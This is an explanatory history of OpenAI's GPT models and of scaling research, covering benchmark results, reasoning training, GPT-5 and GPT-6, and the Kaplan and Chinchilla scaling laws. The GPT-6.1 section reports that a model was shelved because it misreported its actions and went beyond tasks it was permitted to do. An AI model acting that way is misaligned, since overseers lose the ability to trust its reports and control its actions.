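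In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chat interface to a model from GPT-3.5, the generation between GPT-3 and GPT-4. To many people it looked like a sudden advance, although OpenAI's paying customers already had access to models trained on human preferences. Outside researchers knew little about how GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 fell short of a passing score on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. The researchers had no information about the model's origin, design or retraining, so they could say little about why it did badly in certain areas of law.

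### GPT-4: large gains from undisclosed changes

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) only outlines the method. GPT-4 is a Transformer, pre-trained on next-token prediction and then trained on human preferences, and it accepts images as well as text. OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety, but published a long list of test results.

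| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about the 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about the 90th) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about the 40th) | 163 (about the 88th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
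| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |

The bar exam became the best-known of these results. Its percentiles make the change look larger than the scores do, and they depend on the comparison group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports an objection from the legal scholar Eric Martínez that the 90th-percentile figure came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so they scored lower than test-takers in general. The objection weakens the comparison with people but not with GPT-3.5, which was tested on the same exam.

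A second doubt is whether GPT-4 had seen the exam questions during training. OpenAI searched its training data for them, ran each exam again without the questions it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. Outsiders could not repeat this check. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that nobody can judge the significance of the bar exam result without knowing how OpenAI trained the model and on what data.

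Independent tests with new questions avoid this problem. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) gave both models a university exam on algorithms. GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points, about the same as the average student and 3.5 more than GPT-3.5, although the graders knew which answers were GPT-4's. The gain was clear but much smaller than the one on the bar exam. OpenAI's own comparison on everyday requests also showed a moderate gain, with people preferring GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts.

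OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after preference training, so its exam results came mainly from pre-training. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether OpenAI improved the pre-training with more compute, better text or a better method.

### Which of the changes were breakthroughs

The strongest candidates for breakthroughs are the Transformer, generative pre-training, prompting with examples and preference training. All four had close precursors. Each could still be a breakthrough, but because of those precursors, most of the credit goes to work that came before the GPT models.

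The Transformer has the best claim to being a new design. GPT-1's ablation is not enough to establish this, since it showed only a modest gain of 5.6 points over a one-layer LSTM, but later controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. Every GPT model has been a Transformer, so the design cannot by itself explain why GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, though it may explain why making GPT-2 larger worked so well.

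Pre-training raised GPT-1's average score by 14.8 points, the largest effect in that paper, but Dai and Le had published the basic method three years earlier. ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT-1 all appeared in 2018, which suggests that several groups were in a position to take the next step. If generative pre-training was a breakthrough, it took several teams several years, and GPT-1 was a successful step late in that process.

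Prompting with examples came more from scaling up than from a new method. OpenAI had already put example pairs into GPT-2's translation prompts, and it trained GPT-3 in almost the same way. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and it calls it plausible that learning from examples would improve with size. The extent of the improvement was harder to foresee, and some skills, such as arithmetic, appeared abruptly. Together with GPT-2's unplanned ability in French, these results are the best evidence in the series that scaling up a known method can surprise the researchers.

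Preference training fits the definition of a breakthrough most closely, at least for following instructions. It took little compute, and a model trained this way followed instructions better than one a hundred times larger that lacked it. But its inventors had developed it for other purposes, and Ouyang and colleagues called their work a direct application of it. They were especially encouraged that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though very little of its extra training involved either. These abilities probably depended on what GPT-3 had learned in pre-training, so the gain was partly a product of scale.

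### What a case history leaves out

This history can establish where an idea came from but not how much it contributed. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI changed the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the text, the length of the context window and the pattern of attention, so comparing the two models measures only the combined effect. Brown and colleagues made a better comparison by training eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each, so the differences among them come mostly from size. But they did not train GPT-2 on GPT-3's text, or the reverse, so their paper doesn't show how much the better data helped.

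Working backwards from a successful model also makes progress look more orderly than it was. The line from Dai and Le to GPT-4 looks like a series of modest steps because it leaves out work that did not lead to GPT-4. In 2019 it was far from clear that this line was the right one. Google's BERT, which reads text in both directions, was ahead on many tasks, and Radford and colleagues wrote in the GPT-2 paper that they did not know whether more data and a larger model would make up for reading in only one direction. Other researchers were trying networks that reuse the same layers repeatedly, or that add parameters without adding computation. Some of this work later proved useful, but a history of the GPT series would mention little of it. OpenAI did not publish most of its own failed experiments.

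The papers for GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 list the number of layers, the sources of text and many of the training settings, so a reader can check the claim that little changed. OpenAI disclosed too little about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to allow the same check. GPT-4 may have been mainly a larger GPT-3, or it may have depended on an important invention that OpenAI kept secret. The company's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss does not show which, because it based the forecast on smaller models trained by the same undisclosed method, and those would have shared any such invention.

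## The record after GPT-4: reasoning training, GPT-5 and GPT-6

After GPT-4, OpenAI improved its models mainly by enlarging pre-training and, from 2024, by also using reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems at length. The company published few details of either method. But GPT-4.5 relied mainly on larger pre-training, and o1 and o3 mainly on reinforcement learning, so their results can be used to compare the two methods in a way that results from earlier GPT models could not.

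### GPT-4.5: more pre-training

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. It credited the improvement to more compute and data and some design changes. The table gives the figures OpenAI published at the launch for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o (its main model since May 2024) and o3-mini (a small reasoning model released a month earlier).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
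|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test, and its AIME score was almost four times as high, but many people found it disappointing, according to the news site Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told the site that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. It also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token.

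The release of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm press reports from late 2024 that pre-training was reaching its limits. A flattening loss curve would have been direct evidence, but OpenAI published no loss curve for the model. The scores support the narrower conclusion that by early 2025 more pre-training was a poor way to improve ability in mathematics and programming, because a much cheaper method gave better results.

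### How reasoning training works

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's first, o1, appeared in September 2024. The company said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025, in a paper titled *DeepSeek-R1*. Its simplest experiment, R1-Zero, started from the pre-trained base of DeepSeek-V3 and used no worked examples from people. Training repeated four steps:

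1. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several attempts, each with its own working.
2. A program scores each attempt, mainly by checking the final answer. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests.
3. The learning algorithm compares each score with those of the other attempts at the same question.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts that did better than average, and less likely to write the others.

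The third step uses a simple formula:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Four reach the right answer and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, including the working. InstructGPT's training needed a second network to predict what people would like, but here a short program can do the scoring.

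The model learns whatever kind of working tends to end in correct answers, without being told how to reason. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. R1-Zero's working was often hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and added further stages afterwards. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about level with o1.

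R1-Zero is unusually good evidence because the first and last scores come from the same base model, so more pre-training cannot explain the difference. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, or roughly 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3.

The method still depends on pre-training. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they have the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model must be good enough to succeed occasionally. DeepSeek also applied the R1-Zero procedure to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which reached only 47.0% on AIME. R1-Zero's own base, V3, has 671 billion parameters. The two base models differ in more than size, but the result suggests that reasoning training helps a stronger base model more.

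### Whether reasoning training was a breakthrough

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o solved about 12% of AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. GPT-4.5, which gives a rough idea of what could have been achieved by only making the model larger, scored about half as high as o1. Reasoning training also introduced a second way to use compute, because o1 could improve its answers by working longer with the same parameters. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score to 83%. The definition of a breakthrough requires a large gain that the old method could not match at similar cost.

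But the main ideas were not new. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put worked examples into a model's prompt. This raised the score of Google's largest language model on school word problems from 18% to 57% without extra training. In *STaR*, published the same year, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. On a test of common sense, their 6-billion-parameter model roughly matched a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

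In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained one network to judge each step of a solution and another to judge only the outcome, then used each to choose among many attempts at a problem. The step-level judge picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the outcome-level judge for 72%. DeepSeek also tried step-level checking but abandoned it. Its R1-Zero is closer to STaR, an earlier method, and differs mainly in learning from failures as well as successes and in starting from a far stronger model.

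Smooth progress after o1 is a weaker objection to calling it a breakthrough, because any method that scales will improve smoothly once researchers have found it, however inventive it was. OpenAI's launch charts showed o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily each time the compute for reinforcement learning, or for working on each question, was multiplied by the same factor. The charts gave no compute figures, so outsiders could not calculate how much compute each improvement took. The step from o1 to o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and released in April 2025, was incremental, but that does not show that o1 was too. OpenAI said that it had increased training compute by a further order of magnitude, and o3 scored 92% on AIME 2024.

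Other companies caught up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1, and Alibaba and Google had shown reasoning models before the end of 2024. This suggests that the necessary ingredients were widely available, though the discovery may still have been hard, since the later companies already knew that something like o1 could work.

A more serious objection is that reasoning training may not give a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reasoning-trained versions, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved more of the problems. In those experiments, the training made the models choose good lines of reasoning more reliably but did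 not teach them new ones. The training still greatly helps a person who wants one correct answer. The models in the study also had much less reinforcement learning than the later GPT models.

Reasoning training can therefore reasonably be called a breakthrough for problems whose answers a program can check. The case is weaker for other work. When OpenAI asked people to compare an early version of o1 with GPT-4o, they preferred o1 for mathematics and programming but not for personal writing. As with preference training, much of the credit belongs to a series of earlier papers and to pre-trained base models.

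### GPT-5: a better model from a smaller run

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning training, the developer could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

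OpenAI could have built a better model still by applying its reasoning training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires longer, more expensive experiments and more good training problems, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. The publication Transformer also cites a shortage of chips. A hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4, in line with earlier generations, would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You estimated that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

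All this concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to projections cited by Epoch AI. GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. The accounting is even harder if a larger model writes training text for a smaller one.

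Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, go further and claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If so, OpenAI ran something like the R1-Zero experiment over several product generations. But OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Kourabi and Patel do not say how they know. They also describe OpenAI feeding data from its reinforcement learning back into an intermediate stage of training, so even a shared base may have changed.

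Much of the work behind these models went into building more tasks and simulated environments for them to practise on. One public method for making programming tasks, which Kourabi and Patel describe, starts with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software. A program restores the code to its state before each change and runs the project's tests. The change becomes a task only if at least one test fails before it, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before stops working. Only 21,336 tasks meet these conditions. OpenAI has also bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, on which models learn to click and type. All of this gradually extends one method to more kinds of work, without introducing a new principle of learning.

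Small releases could still bring large gains. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, four weeks after GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that it scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, against 17.6% for GPT-5.1. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of realistic programming tasks, the score rose only from 50.8% to 55.6%. On a test of professional work, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, against 38.8% for GPT-5, which had come out four months earlier, though the article describes this rise as the gain of a single month.

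### GPT-6 Astra: a larger run and new training together

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little under two months after GPT-5.6 (Engadget, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the model came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. It was also the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training.

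Total compute depends on the type of chip and the length of the run as well as the number of chips. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 took about 25,000 older GPUs for 90 to 100 days, and the next generation of chips is about three times as fast, by You's estimate. If Astra had used 100,000 of these newer chips for the same length of time, it would have had about 12 times GPT-4's compute. Even newer chips or a longer run would raise the figure, but OpenAI has not published enough to determine whether Astra came near the hundredfold steps of the early series.

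OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Brockman declined to discuss its size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and gives these results:

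| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 7.8% | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| ExploitBench, software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | Not given |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional work in several steps | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
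| DeepSWE, software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| LifeSciBench, life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | Not given |

"Leap" fairly describes the results on the first three tests. The ExploitBench result is especially informative because the flaws were so recent that they were unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI changed two settings in the software that runs the model, so some of the increase may not come from the model itself. Scores in the last two rows barely rose, though they had plenty of room to, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad index moved by only 0.3 points.

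Astra looks less sudden when compared with the column for Claude, Anthropic's series of models. Claude Fable 5.1 had already scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Astra beat that score by only 12 points, though it beat OpenAI's previous model by 42. Fable 5.1 was a minor release, and it scored 31 points higher than Fable 5, which had scored 21.4%.

OpenAI changed the scale of the run, the base model and the supervision at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. Outsiders could tell only if OpenAI trained a smaller model with Astra's method, or a model of Astra's size with the old method, and published the results.

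### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI planned to keep the base and apply more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

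GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, at less than a third of the cost on both. On OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, it scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and generated 22% fewer tokens.

Part of the saving came from OpenAI's decision to cut its prices per token by 20%. If the model also used 22% fewer tokens on everything, the cost per task would fall by about 38%. Artificial Analysis found a similar drop across its tests, from $6.24 to $4.00 per task, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The threefold savings that OpenAI advertised therefore apply to particular tests. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in the same release, may be the more impressive result. It matched GPT-6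 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 per task, less than eleven weeks after that model's launch.

Comparisons with competitors need similar care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that when OpenAI claimed GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, it was comparing Astra below its maximum reasoning setting with Fable at its maximum. Fable's score also left out nine of the 122 tasks.

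### Version numbers, small releases and larger runs

Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an advance. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, and the most important change of the period first appeared in o1, which was not a numbered GPT model. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, a similar gain without a new whole number.

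On some tests, minor releases account for nearly all of the progress. GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 Sol 92.5% and GPT-6 Astra 95.0%. Minor releases contributed about 75 of the 77 points gained in ten months, though GPT-5.6 Sol's score left GPT-6 little room to improve. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, almost all of the gain came with GPT-6. Someone could therefore argue for either gradual progress or sudden leaps by choosing which test to cite.

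A minor version need not be a minor change to the method, either. Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026) presented GPT-5.5 as important to the next phase of OpenAI's work, but its version number doesn't show whether it had a new base or only more reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained GPT-6.1 Astra but never released it to the public. It meant to build on that model, so the next release could contain the work of two steps.

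Developers have alternated between larger runs and new training methods for a fairly simple economic reason. Before reasoning models, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so multiplying post-training by ten added only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase would make the two stages equal and nearly double the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the two stages would be equal in about eight months, and further improvement would again require much more total compute. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits the prediction.

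Brockman told Stratechery that progress looks exponential from a distance but consists of "paradigm shifts" up close. The record since GPT-4 partly supports this. There was one clear shift, to reasoning training, and OpenAI spent the next two years scaling it up, finding new tasks for it and eventually combining it with a much larger training run.

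## Scaling experiments: how predictable larger models are

Scaling experiments isolate the effect of size, which comparisons between successive GPT models cannot do. Researchers train a family of models with the same method, varying only the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute, and record each model's loss. They fit a curve to the results and extend it to models larger than any they have trained. If they later train a larger model and its loss falls on the curve, the effect of scaling up that method was predictable, at least up to that size.

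The curve is usually a power law:

loss = k × scale^(−a)

When loss follows a power law, each tenfold increase in scale lowers it by the same percentage. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper.

### The first loss curves

The year before GPT-1, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested how much the neural networks of the time gained from more data (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They chose leading designs for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained each one on a small fraction of its dataset, then repeatedly doubled the fraction, searching for the best model size each time. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

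In all four fields, error fell as a power law once the network had enough data to do better than guessing. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 for models that predict the next word to 0.35 for image recognition, whereas existing theory had mostly suggested 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data at an exponent of 0.5, but almost 40,000 times as much at the 0.066 that the team measured for word prediction.

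Hestness and colleagues also compared network designs and learning algorithms, but found nothing that made a line steeper. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost identical exponents. A different learning algorithm lowered the loss of letter-by-letter models by about 5%, which at their exponent of roughly 0.095 was equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much text. They saw data and compute as the lower-risk way to make progress, because new designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany". The Transformer may be an exception to their finding about slopes, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

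In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), published a few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the Transformer's loss changed with scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, falling with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training text and 0.050 for compute, as long as nothing else limited the model. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered, as changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold altered the loss by only a few per cent. They saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest scales they tested, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

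Developers could also use these curves to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger.

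### Chinchilla and the balance between size and text

Developers followed that advice. By early 2022 the largest language models had up to 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but most had still trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found this was a poor use of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and training tokens in three ways.

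For one of the estimates, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. The smallest models had too little capacity, and the largest used up the budget before they had seen enough text, so an intermediate size had the lowest loss. Plotting this best size against compute for all nine budgets and drawing a line through the points showed how the best size grows with compute.

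| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for text | Best use of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the text |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best points on training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the text |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the text |
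| Hoffmann and colleagues, single equation | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the text |

The team then tested the result on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of them. On reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams, it scored 82.3%, against Gopher's 71.6%. It also cost about a quarter as much to run.

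Chinchilla was an imperfect test. The researchers had also switched to a better learning algorithm and slightly changed how they split text into tokens. Its training text was more than four times as large, so it was also more likely to include some of the test material. There were only two comparable runs at that scale. But the gain was large and appeared on almost every kind of task, as predicted from the smaller experiments.

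### The formula at work on GPT-3

The single equation in the table gives the loss for any combination of size and text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for seeing a limited amount of text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Applied to GPT-3, they give these results:

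| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Same compute, less size and more text | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
| Ten times the compute, same balance as the row above | 161 billion | 3.2 trillion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.88 |

Moving compute from parameters to text lowers the loss by about 0.04 without using more compute, roughly half the reduction that a further tenfold increase in compute would bring. GPT-3's main weakness was too little training text. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.94 after 300 billion tokens, because only the part of the loss caused by limited model size would disappear. These values are not comparable with the 1.73 that Branwen used for GPT-3, since loss depends on the test text and on how software splits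 it into tokens.

The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart DeepMind had published. They fitted the equation again and found that the original fit did not match the data. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

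Their corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *α* = 0.3478 and *β* = 0.3658. With these, GPT-3's allocation gives a loss of about 2.01 and the rebalanced one about 1.99, so the gain is less than half as large. The advice still holds, and is more consistent than before. DeepMind had used 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, and its other two estimates supported that figure, but the original constants implied about 70 at the same budget. The corrected constants give about 20.

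The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always twenty. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from DeepSeek in which better text lowered it. The twenty-token rule also minimises loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,875 per parameter.

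### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's original result and then corrected one part of the method at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Their initial reproduction gave an exponent for parameters of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before a later adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

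1. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The omission understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
2. Training normally begins with a warm-up, during which the algorithm makes smaller adjustments than usual. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models needed extra text just to get through it. Matching the warm-up to the size of the model lowered the exponent to 0.60.
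3. They had also used similar training settings for all sizes, including about half a million tokens for each adjustment. At small budgets, this left time for only a few hundred adjustments. Tuning the settings for each size brought the exponent to 0.50, in line with Chinchilla.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the way the adjustments shrink towards the end of training. Correcting this made little difference, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without shrinking the adjustments at all.

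Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a simpler explanation. They started from the Chinchilla equation, left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of the count, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated models in the same range of sizes. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. Pearce and Song therefore attribute most of the discrepancy to counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute a little over a third of the discrepancy they studied to counting and the rest to training settings. In both explanations, the errors were worst for small models, which tilted the line, and extending it to models the size of GPT-3 made the effect much larger.

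Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary parameters because their curves looked much cleaner without them. The curves fit closely over many orders of magnitude, but that did not prevent a serious mistake. Correcting it took careful measurement and tuning but no new network design.

### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI put scaling curves to a harder test with GPT-4 by predicting its final loss in advance. Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training text.

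OpenAI needed the forecast because trying many settings at GPT-4's full size was too expensive. It worked out the method on small models and used the curve to predict how the large model would perform. Such forecasts let a company plan a larger model as an engineering project, with a budget and an expected result.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming tasks in HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the following equation, in which *C* is compute:

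average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

On a logarithmic scale, a rise in the pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%, so slow early progress on a difficult problem is still visible. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

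Because some problems were left out, this success is only limited evidence that larger models are predictable. If small models almost never solve a problem, researchers cannot estimate their pass rate, so they have no trend to extend. A new ability would be most noticeable on those problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". On the Hindsight Neglect test, for instance, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

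### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast, partly because a model produces its own training data as it trains. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a 2023 project on single agents, whose average scores rose too unevenly to extrapolate. The researchers instead measured an agent by the least compute needed to match its score. Few other studies existed before reasoning models renewed interest in the subject.

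Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a usable curve for language models. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

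*R₀* is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 2, close to the value for the team's final method, the model has made a fifth of its eventual gain at half of *C_mid*, four fifths at twice *C_mid* and 94% at four times *C_mid*.

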